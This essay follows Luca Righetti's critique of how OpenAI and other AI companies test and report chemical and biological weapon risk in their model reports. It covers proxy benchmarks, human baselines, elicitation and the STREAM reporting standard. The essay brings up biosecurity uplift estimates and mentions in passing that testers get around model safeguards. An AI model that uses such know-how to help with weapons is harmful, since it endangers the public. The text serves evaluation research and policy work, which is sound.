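# Luca Righetti's critique of how AI companies report chemical and biological risk tests

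## What the tests are for, and when a test can rule danger out

In September 2024, OpenAI released the language model o1-preview and said that it did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. In November, the researcher Luca Righetti replied that OpenAI's published test results did not show this. He wrote that he could not tell whether the model was dangerous, and that he did not know whether OpenAI could either.

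AI companies usually publish a document with each major new model that describes its tests and risks. They call it a system card or model card, and "model report" here covers both. Part of a model report covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would help cause serious harm. A person would have to use the model's help to cause harm with chemical and biological (ChemBio) weapons, or with the wider class called CBRN, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests are therefore concerned with uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had, such as internet search. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift, because the textbook was already available.

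Companies can't measure uplift on the real task, because that would mean asking people to build a weapon. They rely instead on proxy tests, which are easier or safer stand-ins. For example, multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedure can stand in for work in a wet lab, where people handle chemicals and biological material by hand. Righetti and OpenAI disagree about what such a test can prove.

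Righetti's background is in policy and grant-making. He has a degree in economics, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in December 2021 joined Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. While working there, he wrote *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) in a personal capacity, and disclosed that his employer had funded two of the three tests he examined. He later moved to GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he leads a team on national security risks from advanced AI. He says in his account for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, that he also helps the evaluation non-profit METR make system cards more rigorous.

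### What "medium" and "high" meant

The company policy in force at the time, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels of CBRN risk: low, medium, high and critical. A low-risk model is about as helpful as textbooks and search engines. A medium-risk model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to existing experts who want to create a known threat. A model is high-risk if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it helps so much that anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, could create a CBRN threat. At the critical level, people could create a threat without even that training. In the dispute over o1-preview, a "novice" is a person with at most basic training.

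OpenAI said it drew the line there because helping people who already have the expertise adds limited risk, whereas putting such weapons within reach of beginners is "a major increase in accessibility, which requires drastic action".

OpenAI could release a medium-risk model, and Righetti notes that it had not committed to any special precautions for doing so. "High" was a risk threshold, a level at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI could not deploy a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to medium, and it also had to strengthen its security against theft of the model. Righetti's examples of safeguards are removing CBRN-related material from the training data and training the model to refuse more reliably. OpenAI also mentioned restricting the release to trusted parties. A high rating would have delayed o1-preview or narrowed its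 release, but would not have banned it permanently.

OpenAI's system card (2024) rated o1-preview medium risk because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. OpenAI did not extend this judgment to non-experts because making such a threat takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". While it was still developing wet-lab tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI used question sets on laboratory protocols as "an early indicator". It also used a set on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and mostly learn by doing or from colleagues.

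### The two conditions

Righetti's rule is that a proxy test only supports the claim that a model cannot help a novice if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it.

A test can rule danger out when passing it is a prerequisite for the dangerous ability. Suppose that any model able to coach a beginner through laboratory work could also answer a certain set of questions. Then a model that cannot answer them cannot coach the beginner, and its failure rules that danger out. Passing shows only that a model meets one of the many requirements for coaching.

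If a test is harder than helping a novice, or simply different from it, a model may fail the test and still be dangerous. Righetti makes this complaint about Cloning Scenarios, a set of intricate questions on copying and joining DNA that the start-up FutureHouse wrote to see whether models can assist professional biologists. Some viruses may require simpler cloning than these questions do, and some CBRN threats involve no cloning at all. A pass on a hard test is more worrying, but it shows that the model is dangerous only if the test covers everything that helping a novice requires. A model that answers questions about DNA fragments very well might still be unable to guide a beginner through a week of cell culture.

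Failing an easy test is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 in 100 models able to help a novice would pass, as would 40 in 100 models unable to help. Someone who starts with a 10 percent estimate that a new model can help should lower it to about 1 percent if the model fails, and raise it only to about 21 percent if it passes. As models in general improve, more of the harmless ones pass. Once 80 in 100 of them do, a pass raises the estimate from 10 percent to only about 12, which is hardly worth the cost of running the test.

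Both conditions include the word "clearly", so whoever publishes the results has to report enough for readers to judge whether the conditions are met. To recognise a clear failure, a reader needs a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, because whether 60 percent is a good score depends on the test. The reader also needs to know about elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to get the model's best performance. A model that fails under weak elicitation may pass when it is set up properly. On Righetti's reading, none of the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI cited met both conditions.

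The sample scorecard in OpenAI's own framework applies the same standard. It gives low ratings because a model scores far below humans on questions about cyberattacks, or because biology undergraduates with the model and a search engine write no better instructions for producing a dangerous agent than they do with a search engine alone.

OpenAI could answer that its claim about novices never rested on the question sets. It gave a general reason instead, that making weapons takes manual skill that a model cannot replace. But the definition of high risk concerns assistance, which a model can give without doing the manual work itself. A model that can explain to a beginner why the cells in an experiment died supplies part of the skill the beginner lacks. Only testing can show whether models do this well enough, and OpenAI itself had classified the question sets as tests of wet-lab capabilities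 and tacit knowledge.

A more awkward problem for the rule is that calling a test "easier" assumes a common scale of difficulty. In the comments on Righetti's post, the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, pointed out that an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48 percent on FutureHouse's ProtocolQA, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 53 percent. On BioLP-bench they scored 7 and 17 percent. The two tests supposedly measure the same skill, yet the models scored close together on one and far apart on the other, and the commenter knew of no explanation. If the gap between models depends that much on the choice of test, then calling a test clearly easier than a real task needs its own justification.

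Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a way to build that defence into the design of the tests. A team starts from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. His example tests whether a model can walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. The team may then use any test that is easier to run, if it can argue that a model must pass it to do well on the limit eval. A model that does well on the limit eval might still lack the dangerous capability, but Karnofsky argued that developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly, because they would have no practical way left to check.

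### Why companies keep moving to harder tests

Righetti described the same lopsidedness in general terms three months before his critique of o1-preview, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The post follows an imaginary chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a bioweapon.

The executive first tests what the model knows. Models already scored in the top 1 percent of Biology Olympiad test-takers, but sceptics objected that anyone could look such facts up, so experts write questions that a search engine cannot answer. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, had run such a test and found that the best models did as well as biology PhD students who spent an hour on each question with internet access. That test still measured knowledge, whereas laboratory work means adapting a written procedure,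 or protocol, to particular equipment and conditions, often over several failed attempts.

The next test therefore gives the model a protocol that has gone wrong and asks it to find the fault. FutureHouse had built such a test, and models at the time scored well below PhD-level researchers on it. A company could release a model on the strength of that result. Clymer and colleagues, whom Righetti cites, call this an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it is incapable of the harm. The test stopped offering that reassurance in the month after the post appeared, when OpenAI reported that o1-preview's score on FutureHouse's troubleshooting questions about matched the experts'.

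Even if a model passes, a layperson may not know what to ask it, or may be too clumsy to act on the answer. Someone who has never used a pipette, the hand-held tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid, can easily measure wrongly or contaminate the tip. So the executive sets up practical tasks in a supervised laboratory and compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Righetti lists three objections that remain credible even if the model helps there too. The tasks may have been too easy, since a mild cold virus is simpler to make than smallpox. Most terrorists have no professional laboratory, and a makeshift one creates its own problems. And an attack requires materials and planning as well as biology.

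Righetti wrote of all these tests that "If an AI fails, it's probably safe", but success doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. Companies respond to each success by making the next test harder. He thought this was precarious because models were improving so quickly. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the UK institute had seen accuracy rise from about 5 percent to 60 percent in two years. He warned that if company executives were right about the pace of progress, models might match experts on every existing dangerous capability test as soon as 2025 or 2026. Many decision-makers might still find the evidence too weak to justify locking down a model or pausing its development, and if the model was dangerous, nobody would have a test ready to persuade them. He wanted the field to agree in advance on tests hard enough that passing them would justify action, and to work backwards from a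 large randomised trial with real novices.

The forecast about scores held up well. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write that frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Such scores settle little, partly because, as they point out, the benchmarks do not measure whether a novice can get expert-level help from the model or use it over a long, complicated task.

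One reader of the August post proposed several levels of test for different degrees of danger. If passing a mid-level test triggered only moderate precautions, the test would not need to prove that a model could enable someone to become a bioterrorist. OpenAI's framework had levels, but it attached no special precautions to medium, so almost everything depended on whether a model reached high.

### Is the missing laboratory skill much of a barrier?

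Both OpenAI's claim and Righetti's sequence of tests assume that a lack of hands-on skill keeps novices from making weapons. A reader's reply to the August post called this a weak defence. The reader, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, argued that people with radical beliefs and science degrees are not hard to find, and that any of the many people who have spent a month in a wet lab could teach a beginner the basic movements. Most first attempts at a protocol fail, but that offers little reassurance if many people can each make several.

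Righetti's later work supports part of this. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated how many people could already synthesise a virus in a laboratory. He estimated that about one in five of some 150,000 wet-lab biology PhDs could do it, along with one in a hundred of 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and one in a thousand of 200 million others. After allowing for attempts that others would catch or stop, he arrived at roughly 89,000 capable people, with a 90 percent range from 23,000 to 405,000. These are subjective estimates, though the medians from a panel of six subject experts and five forecasters were close to his overall results. Many of the experts he interviewed said that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and his sources disagree about how hard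 the tacit skills are to acquire.

Yet by the same figures 99 in 100 science graduates could not do it, so the barrier must consist of more than pipetting. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, of which Righetti was a senior author, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus. Among those who had only the internet, 55 percent kept cells alive and growing to the required standard, but only 6.6 percent finished the whole core sequence. Of those who also had mid-2025 AI models, 5.2 percent finished it. These results suggest that beginners can pick up the basic handling within weeks, much as the reader said, but that few can string all the steps together, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

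The objection also affects what counts as uplift. A commenter on the August post asked what would follow if novices often succeeded both with and without AI. The reply was that this would be bad news about the world, but safeguards on models would then do little to reduce the risk. Righetti's estimates suggest a more worrying case, in which many people are already capable and a good AI coach still adds many more. If models enabled a further 10 percent of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and gave competent help with planning an attack, his count of capable people would rise from about 89,000 to about 980,000.

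Under the two-condition rule, danger is harder to rule out if lab skills are less of a barrier than OpenAI supposed. If the people of concern already have basic skills such as pipetting, they need less help from a model, and helping them is an easier task. Fewer proxy tests are then clearly easier than that task, and a model's failure on any of the others is not evidence of safety.

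## The o1-preview tests and OpenAI's next report

OpenAI used three multiple-choice tests as early indicators of whether o1-preview could help with laboratory work. Two of them, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, belong to LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's public collection of biology questions. OpenAI created the third, a test of tacit knowledge, with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced with dangerous pathogens in national security work. All three tests concern biology, so they have little bearing on chemical weapons. OpenAI said in its September system card that it focused on biological threats because they have the lowest barriers to entry.

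The card lists scores for several versions of the model, including one without the safety training that OpenAI adds before a launch and a near-final one with it. OpenAI gave the finished model's score only for ProtocolQA.

| Test (scores in percent) | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safety training | o1-preview, near-final | o1-preview, final | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 57.4 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 81 | 79 |
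| Tacit knowledge | not given | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 | not given | not given |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 36.4 | not given | 60 |

The expert scores come from FutureHouse because OpenAI published none for these tests. Righetti's post, which ran on the blog Planned Obsolescence and two forums, gave 74.5 and 69.1 percent as near-final scores, but the labels on OpenAI's charts appear to assign those figures to the version without safety training. This apparent mix-up changes none of his conclusions, and that version is arguably the better guide to a model's abilities, since refusals can hide them.

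### ProtocolQA

FutureHouse's ProtocolQA tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures, each of which has a planted error or a missing detail. Righetti considered it a relatively easy test of wet-lab skill, especially because it is multiple choice, so he would have counted a clear failure as solid evidence of safety.

o1-preview did not clearly fail. The final model scored 81 percent, against about 79 percent for human experts using Google. On 108 questions, a score of 81 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 72 to 87 percent. Even the near-final version's 73 percent has an interval of 64 to 81, so neither score is clearly different from the experts'. OpenAI pointed out that o1-preview had "meaningfully outperformed GPT-4o" but did not mention how experts do. Righetti added that it was unclear whether the model had internet access, as the experts did. With a browser,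 or with a novice checking its answers, it might do better still.

Before the release of o1, the full model that followed o1-preview, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart (UK AISI) tested it and got a less impressive result. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 appeared weaker than the experts on ProtocolQA. Scoring may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's charts are labelled "Consensus@32", which usually means taking a model's most common answer out of 32 to even out random slips. US AISI, which ran the published biology tests, apparently scored single answers here. It also gave experts the marks a random guess would earn on average for any question they had declined to answer. Whether o1-preview matched the experts may therefore depend on the set-up. A company that wants to rule out danger should use the set-up that favours the model, because a real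 user can also ask the same question many times.

There is also some doubt about what a failing score would have shown. The research group Epoch AI pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that ProtocolQA's errors are artificial and that anyone planning an attack could look up the correct public protocol. A novice is more likely to struggle with contaminated cells than with a misprinted instruction, and a model that is poor at spotting misprints might still be decent at explaining contamination. Doing well on ProtocolQA is therefore a less certain prerequisite for coaching a novice than Righetti supposed. This objection doesn't help OpenAI, because it means that even a failing score would have been weaker evidence that the model couldn't coach one.

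### Tacit knowledge

Gryphon's questions are supposed to be obscure to outsiders. To answer some of them, a person would have to know people in the field or track down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers. Only people who had tried the procedure would know the rest. Righetti thought the test seemed harder than ProtocolQA, but he couldn't tell how much harder, because neither OpenAI nor Gryphon had shared example questions. He accepted that a clear failure could be decent evidence of safety.

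OpenAI gave no human baseline for judging scores of 67 or 69 percent, so nobody outside the company could recognise a failure. Righetti pointed to well-known tests on which nobody could fairly expect full marks. Only 74 percent of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43 percent of those in the virology part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar faults, a score of 69 percent might already be as good as an expert's. An average can also hide a very high score on one pathogen behind a low score on another, which matters because an attacker needs only one pathogen.

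OpenAI wrote that o1-preview without safety training "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o here. The difference was 2.4 percentage points, which Righetti called pretty trivial, and the near-final version scored the same as GPT-4o. He wondered whether the final model had done much better. OpenAI had said it noted the final model's improvements "where appropriate", so the lack of a note may mean that little changed. But on high-school-level hacking challenges in the same card, o1-preview went from 26.7 percent in the near-final version to 43 percent in the final one.

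### Cloning Scenarios

Each question describes several cloning steps and asks about the end product, such as the length of the resulting DNA. According to FutureHouse, experts need specialised software and 10 to 60 minutes per question, and get 60 percent right. Guessing would score about 20 percent. The two versions of o1-preview scored 36 and 39 percent. This was the only test with a visible gap between the model and the experts.

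Righetti noted in a footnote that four of OpenAI's five published results were exactly 39.4 percent, and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement. He put the number of questions at 41, while the card has 33. The card's number fits the scores, since 13 right answers out of 33 make 39.4 percent and no whole number out of 41 does. With 33 questions, scores can only move in steps of three percentage points, which makes ties more likely, though five independent sets of answers at this level would still produce four identical scores less than 1 percent of the time. But these models were closely related and answered the same questions, so they probably got many of the same ones right, and the matching scores need not mean that OpenAI made a mistake.

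A test this short also gives imprecise scores. A score of 13 out of 33 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 25 to 56 percent. The upper end is below the experts' score of 60 percent, though that score is somewhat uncertain too.

Righetti's doubts about this gap mostly concerned elicitation. Experts break a cloning problem into many smaller ones, whereas o1-preview had to solve it in one go. A novice might take the model through the problem piece by piece, or get it to teach them the software. As an example, he cited an earlier OpenAI test with long written answers about biology, in which novices scored 20 to 30 percent with only the internet and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o on its own scored perhaps as low as zero, though Righetti conceded that the company might have changed the questions or the grading in between. Even if it had not, a model's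 help with written biology answers may not carry over to keeping exact track of DNA fragments.

The experts also had DNA software, which o1-preview lacked. Righetti reported evidence against his own argument on this point. In their joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave several models, including o1-preview, a programming environment with packages for handling DNA sequences and simulating cloning. The tools clearly improved o1-preview's score on questions about reading and manipulating sequences, but had "no clear effect" on its cloning score.

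Righetti's answer was that better set-ups might exist and that people often need months to find them. Several months after GPT-4 Turbo's release, a Google security team connected it to specialised debugging tools and raised its score on a cyberattack benchmark from roughly 5–25 percent to 75–100 percent. A company can allow for such gains by forecasting them. Anthropic, for example, had found that Claude 3 triggered none of its hard CBRN tests, but estimated a 30 percent chance that the model would trigger at least one within three months. OpenAI published no comparable estimate.

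Later evidence favoured Righetti on this point. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on 18 December 2024, reported that tools helped o1 mainly with DNA and protein sequences. On cloning, their full technical report again found only a marginal effect from tools alone. But o1 matched the experts when the testers gave it the tools and took its most frequent answer over 20 trials. Repetition without tools had not been enough for o1-preview to match them, if OpenAI's "Consensus@32" scores of 36 to 39 percent were majority votes. The o1 result makes the gap between o1-preview and the experts poor evidence of a clear failure, though it does not prove that o1-preview could have closed the gap, because o1 was a different model.

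Nor was the test clearly easier than helping a novice, so even a secure gap would have done little for OpenAI's claim.

### What Righetti concluded

Righetti concluded that he could not tell from these multiple-choice tests whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he did not know whether OpenAI could. He praised OpenAI for defining its risk levels, raising the rating to medium and publishing enough for others to check, and he welcomed the planned wet-lab study.

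The same card's other evidence on laboratory help is mixed. When OpenAI asked PhD-level biologists to compare written answers on biological threats, they judged those from o1-preview without safety training easier to carry out in a lab than human experts' answers 74 percent of the time. That counts against the claim that the model cannot help with hands-on work at all, but the judges were experts rating text, and a beginner might not manage to follow the same instructions. Outside scientists also found that the model left out safety information such as explosive hazards, and six biologists who used it for a week reported invented citations and trouble with very long protocols. A novice would be less likely than an expert to notice such mistakes.

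### Do similar tests measure the same skill?

BioLP-Bench asks for short written answers about faulty protocols. Its creator complained that models with similar scores on ProtocolQA had very different scores on BioLP-Bench. The reply was that each score should be compared with the human baseline. Experts scored 79 percent on ProtocolQA and 38 percent on BioLP-Bench, while o1-preview scored 81 and 36 percent. By that comparison, the two tests could measure much the same skill, with BioLP-Bench about twice as hard.

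BioLP-Bench's creator agreed that the o1-preview results looked consistent, but the older models' results still needed explaining. The creator also doubted that the two groups of experts were comparable, because BioLP-Bench used graduate students for lack of money, while FutureHouse used PhD-level scientists for ProtocolQA. Matching the experts on BioLP-Bench may therefore be a lower standard than matching them on ProtocolQA.

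The answer format probably explains some of the difference in difficulty. A model choosing from a list can eliminate wrong answers without knowing how to solve the problem. US AISI and UK AISI checked this by rewriting five groups of LAB-Bench questions about DNA and protein sequences so that models had to write their own answers. Scores generally fell, except in one group, though many of the wrong answers were off by only one. OpenAI made the same change to ProtocolQA for its next report.

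### The December report

On 5 December 2024, two weeks after Righetti's post, OpenAI published a system card for the full o1 model. OpenAI again rated the model medium risk for CBRN, but much of the laboratory testing was different.

This time OpenAI gave human baselines for the tacit knowledge test. The median expert scored 57 percent, and every model beat that, including o1-preview, which Righetti had suggested might already match experts. No model beat the 80 percent scored by a consensus of experts. The median seems more relevant for judging uplift, because a novice looking for help would be lucky to find one typical expert, let alone a panel.

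For ProtocolQA, OpenAI removed the answer options from all 108 questions and gave the new version to 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of wet-lab experience. Their median score was 42 percent and their consensus score 57 percent. All the models scored below both, although o1 and o1-preview were 8 points ahead of GPT-4o. This is better evidence for OpenAI than anything in the September card. The experts scored far below the 79 percent that FutureHouse had measured for experts on the multiple-choice version. o1-preview had matched the experts on that version but scored below them on the new one, so the list of options had evidently helped it.

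But a harder test makes Righetti's other condition more difficult to meet. If the typical scientist with lab experience gets fewer than half of these questions right, a model doesn't need to get half right to coach a beginner, since many of those scientists could presumably coach one. A model could score somewhat below the median and still be useful. To rule out such help, OpenAI would have needed to show that the models scored far below anyone who could give it.

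The results on BioLP-Bench were closer. o1-preview scored 36 percent and the versions of o1 scored 33 to 34, while the experts averaged 38.4. OpenAI fairly described this as slightly underperforming, but it isn't a clear failure. OpenAI also added 350 virology troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. o1 scored 59 percent on them, and in its commentary OpenAI compared this with GPT-4o's score but not with any human's.

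These changes answered several of Righetti's complaints. He had asked for human baselines and for results on other troubleshooting tests, such as BioLP-Bench. He had also worried that OpenAI might not repeat its tests for later o1 models, because the September card described its evaluations as applying to the whole family. OpenAI did test o1 again. On elicitation, the company now wrote that its results "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks", since better prompting, further training or weeks of use might bring out more. That concession matters because showing that a model cannot help novices requires an upper bound on its abilities.

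OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios from the list of tests in its next report. The omission mattered little by the two-condition rule, but it was the only one of the original three tests on which o1-preview had clearly done worse than the experts. OpenAI did not report a new attempt at it with DNA software.

OpenAI again tested a near-final version of the new model. It now used the released version of o1-preview, at least in the persuasion tests, where a note explains the change. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, argued that the data did not reflect the released o1 model. He also found o1's scores on many of the risk tests so unreasonably poor that he would not take those tests seriously. If he was right about elicitation, the models' shortfall on the open-ended questions is weaker evidence than it looks.

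Righetti's post appeared on two forums, and none of the comments on either is identifiably from OpenAI staff. OpenAI also did not mention the post when it presented the new tests. It said it used an open-ended version of ProtocolQA because that version was harder and more realistic. Recruiting and testing 19 scientists within two weeks would have been fast, so OpenAI had probably started at least some of the changes before the post appeared.

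OpenAI repeated its claim about novices word for word, including the reason about hands-on laboratory skills. It offered no wet-lab results to support the claim and no test of novices working with o1. As before, six experts tried the model on biological questions for a week. In both cards, OpenAI wrote that it uses "indicators" to connect test results with risk levels and that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. It did not publish which scores on these tests would have pointed to a high rating.

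## What a report must disclose for outsiders to check it

A company may fail to describe how it ran a test, give a comparison for judging the score, or explain how it got from the scores to its risk rating. A report can improve in one of these respects but not another. By December 2024, for example, OpenAI was publishing human baselines but still not explaining its risk rating. The leading companies' reports from spring 2025 include a clear case of each omission.

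Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers cannot tell from the report whether the questions call for isolated facts or for reasoning and planning, or how technical an answer had to be. Without these details, readers cannot judge whether a low score would rule out danger.

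Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with experts' scores. Readers could therefore see that the model had improved, but they couldn't tell whether it was as good as an expert.

In its report on o3, OpenAI did not explain why it judged the model to be below the high-risk threshold, or which test results would have changed that judgment. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have made them high-risk. On three of the four biology tests in the report, o3 matched or beat the human experts.

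The missing comparison with experts is the easiest gap to fill, because anyone can look up the experts' scores once a test's makers have published them. But outsiders could not describe Anthropic's private questions or say why OpenAI judged o3 as it did.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, Righetti and seven co-authors published a six-category reporting standard called STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". They based it largely on a checklist Righetti had developed for reading CBRN test reports, then revised it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*).

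| Category | What the company must disclose | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and an example question | Whether the test bears on the danger, and how hard it is |
| Test construction and grading | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what marked the answers | Whether the test is long enough and the marking reliable |
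| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits on computation | Whether a low score reflects the model or a weak set-up |
| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be chance |
| Baseline | The number, qualifications, time and resources of the people who took the test, or the reason for having no human baseline | What level of human skill a score corresponds to |
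| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, the results that would have changed it, a forecast, the time the team had, and any disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

In the threat category, Righetti's two-condition rule becomes a reporting requirement. For full credit, a company must state which score ranges would count as evidence of danger or safety, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. In an invented example, science undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test that is much easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60 percent almost certainly lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so further testing is needed.

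On elicitation, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without its safeguards, because removing them can lower its performance. They note that in two of OpenAI's ChemBio tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher.

If a company rushes its human experts or gives them little reason to try, their scores will be too low, and the model will look more dangerous than it is. A company without human scores can compare its model with other models, but the STREAM paper warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model may look only slightly better than the last while the models become dangerous.

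The interpretation category addresses Righetti's complaint that OpenAI had not explained its rating. A company must name the results that would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also disclose whether it registered these criteria beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside body, which would prevent it from changing them after seeing the scores. In the paper's invented example, a company raises its rating if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the experts' average on two or more tests and raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The company must also disclose how long its safety team had to consider the results, since some teams have had only days or hours before a release.

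STREAM grades only the reporting. A company could satisfy every criterion with badly designed tests and a mistaken risk rating, as long as it gave readers enough information to notice. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe. Because STREAM leaves that judgment out, people who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on what its maker disclosed.

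The information has to be in the model report itself, because a reader who has to assemble the evidence from several documents can easily miss something. A company gets no credit for expert scores that a test's makers published in their own paper unless it repeats them in its report.

The first version of STREAM also covers only ChemBio benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely for dangerous help, and trials with human participants. By Epoch AI's count in June 2025, benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic could therefore have followed STREAM fully without describing most of its biological evaluations.

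### How three reports compared

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed available, though the companies had published them between April and June, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two of the three authors graded the reporting separately. All three then discussed each judgement and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. Because time was short, only one author made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. They sent the findings to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

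STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives. For example, a company describes either its human graders or its automated grader. Counting the criteria for only one option in each case leaves 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that at least one report met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly.

These totals combine the best reporting of each item across every test in all three documents, so no single report disclosed that much. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA test, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. Of the three, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test, but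 it left out the expert scores that the other two included.

The seven unmet criteria include an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic partly disclosed the last of these by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how results on several tests would combine into a higher or lower rating. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only for an indicative list of results that would signal more risk than expected, which the company could revise as it learned more.

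All three graders helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. The totals also give equal weight to omissions of very different importance, so leaving out the number of questions counts as much as leaving out what would have changed the risk rating. The individual cases are more informative than the totals.

### The virology test

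One of these cases concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which all three companies used in some form. SecureBio designed it to measure whether a model can troubleshoot complicated virology experiments. Many questions include images, and the question writers aimed for practical problems whose answers nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

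OpenAI tested o1 and o3 in an easier format than the one SecureBio recommends. It had the models pick the single correct answer from a list, whereas SecureBio's format requires them to identify every correct answer without knowing how many there are. OpenAI reported 59 percent for both models, which suggests no progress from o1 to o3. When SecureBio tested them in the harder format, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44. The easier format may have reached the point where a better model could no longer score higher.

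SecureBio's advice came out only after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. OpenAI disclosed which format it had used but did not tell readers that this choice might hide a difference between the models, although it clearly explained its change to ProtocolQA's format in the same report.

The harder format also gives a fair comparison with people, because the virologists took the test that way. By SecureBio's figures, o1 already scored well above the virologists, and o3 scored about twice as high as they did.

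Reed and colleagues similarly added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results for all six of its ChemBio tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, the researchers had to compare Gemini's score in the easier format with the experts' score in the harder one, which favors the model. They disclose the difference in formats beneath their chart. Outsiders can add a missing baseline, but they can't rerun the company's test under the experts' conditions.

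### Reasons for secrecy

In June 2025, after reviewing the biological tests of eight AI companies, Epoch AI concluded that outsiders could do little more than trust the companies' descriptions. One of its examples was a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Participants who had only the internet scored 25 percent. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125 percent, which no result could have reached if the maximum was 100 percent. Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme, so readers could not tell whether the threshold made sense.

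Companies have several reasons for withholding detail. Describing which steps a model helps with well, or how testers got around its safeguards, could guide an attacker. If a company publishes its test questions, later models may be trained on them and score well from memory. Elicitation techniques can also be commercially valuable.

Epoch AI partly accepted the security argument for withholding details, but nobody can build a weapon from knowing the maximum score on a test. It also pointed out that a company that finds a dangerous capability faces extra safety work, which gives it an incentive to test lightly or report little. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding details for security or to avoid that work.

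STREAM offers two ways around this. A company can black out the sensitive parts of an example question, such as the name of a pathogen, and still show how difficult the task is. OpenAI did this in a study of biological risk in early 2024. Publishing one question also reveals far less of a private test than publishing all of it. If redaction isn't enough, the company can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's public statement about them in the model report. The company then gets the same credit under STREAM as if it had published the details.

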